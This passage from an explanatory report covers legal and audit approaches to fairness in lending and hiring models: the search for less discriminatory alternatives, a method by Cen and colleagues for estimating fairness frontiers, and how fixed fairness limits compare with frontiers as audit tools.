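The third step is to determine whether some available rule performs as well with a smaller gap. A lender using its original rule would win, because no rule earns 66 with a gap below 0.20. The lender with the coarse model is in a weaker position. No rule based on its own model earns 56 with a smaller gap, but a better model with a single cut-off would earn 66 and reduce the gap from 0.30 to 0.20. Whether that model counts as available, and therefore which frontier applies, depends on how much effort the court thinks the lender should have made.

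Better software will not remove all the limits on searching for alternatives. According to Cen and colleagues, theoretical work by Laufer and colleagues shows that identifying the least discriminatory alternative is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. The same work shows that an alternative may be less discriminatory only on the data in which the searcher found it. The first result matters less in court, since a plaintiff legally needs to show only a better rule, not the best one. The second is again a problem of luck, since a plaintiff who tries a thousand models on one sample will probably find one that beats the employer's. The employer can fairly ask to see that model tested on new applicants.

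The plaintiff usually has to do the searching, with less money, expertise and data than the employer, whose supplier may treat the model as a trade secret. Cen and colleagues offer a way to estimate the frontier of a large model from small ones. They derive a formula for the lowest loss at each fairness gap, in which model size and the amount of training data only shift the whole curve up or down.

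1. Obtain test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and of how much data its developer used.
2. Train small models with different fairness penalties, and record the loss and the gap of each.
3. Fit the formula's seven constants to the undominated results. Seven good models are the minimum.
4. Put the contested model's size and training data into the formula to predict the frontier for models of that scale.

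If the contested model lies far from the predicted curve, the plaintiff argues that the employer could have found an alternative cheaply. Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each, training models of several sizes with 100 different penalties. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones, even though the data violated the theory's assumption that group membership is independent of the features.

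The evidence for the method is still thin for use in court. The experiments varied the size of the model but not the amount of data, and the artificial outcomes otherwise followed the form the theory assumes. Several sets of constants fitted the same points well, and fitting seven constants to only seven models would leave no data to check the fit. Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because the models a plaintiff trains are rarely the best possible. But they also suggest fitting a curve that lies entirely below the measured points, which favours the plaintiff. They measure unfairness by the gap in average scores, which can be zero even when the selection rates are far apart. They acknowledge that nobody knows how courts would receive such evidence, but suggest that it could at least support a request for access to the model.

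Some legal scholars, including Black and colleagues, would instead require employers to search for alternatives before using a model. Employers have reasons not to search voluntarily. Cen and colleagues mention the risk that people from other groups will sue and the legal uncertainty since the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

The three-step test was still part of US employment law in October 2026, when Liu and colleagues cited it as the reason for their work. In April 2025, a presidential order had told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, but it did not repeal the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue under that law.

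EU law has no separate step for less discriminatory alternatives. Its equality directives allow a practice that disadvantages a protected group only if the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, which leaves room to argue that a less discriminatory alternative was available. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation, logging and an appropriate level of accuracy. Those records could show which alternatives a developer considered, but thorough documentation of one model doesn't mean the developer tried others.

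### Constraints and frontiers as audit procedures

A fairness constraint is easier to state, check and enforce than Pareto optimality. This is especially true of demographic parity, which an auditor can check without outcome data. New York City already requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools.

Even a simple limit has to allow for sampling error. Suppose a bank promises a selection gap of at most 0.05, and an auditor sees 1,000 decisions for each group, about half of them approvals. The auditor could be 95% confident that the bank had broken its promise only if the measured gap exceeded about 0.087. A regulator who wants tighter enforcement needs more records.

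An auditor who measures only the gap cannot tell whether a lender could earn more at the same gap. In the loan example, a lender with a gap of 0.10 could be earning 64 with group-specific cut-offs or 42 with a lottery between single cut-offs, and the auditor would pass both.

A frontier would expose the waste, but it takes more work to produce than a fixed limit. Someone must choose the measures of performance and fairness, the family of models and the data, and each choice changes the curve. A lender that does all this itself has an incentive to search only a few similar models, because the resulting frontier will pass through the model it already uses. An outside auditor would need fresh data and enough computing power to look for better models. Once the curve is drawn, someone still has to pick a point on it and justify the choice, whereas with a fixed limit that choice is made in advance.

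The two procedures can work together. A regulator could require the lender to publish its frontier, measured on data not used to choose the models, along with a list of the models it tried. The lender would then pick a point on the frontier and defend it, and auditors would enforce the gap at that point as the limit. Both the frontier and the limit would need updating. If a recession lowered the middle band's success probability from 0.6 to 0.5, the lender could reach parity at no cost, and the price of parity would no longer justify a slack of 0.10.
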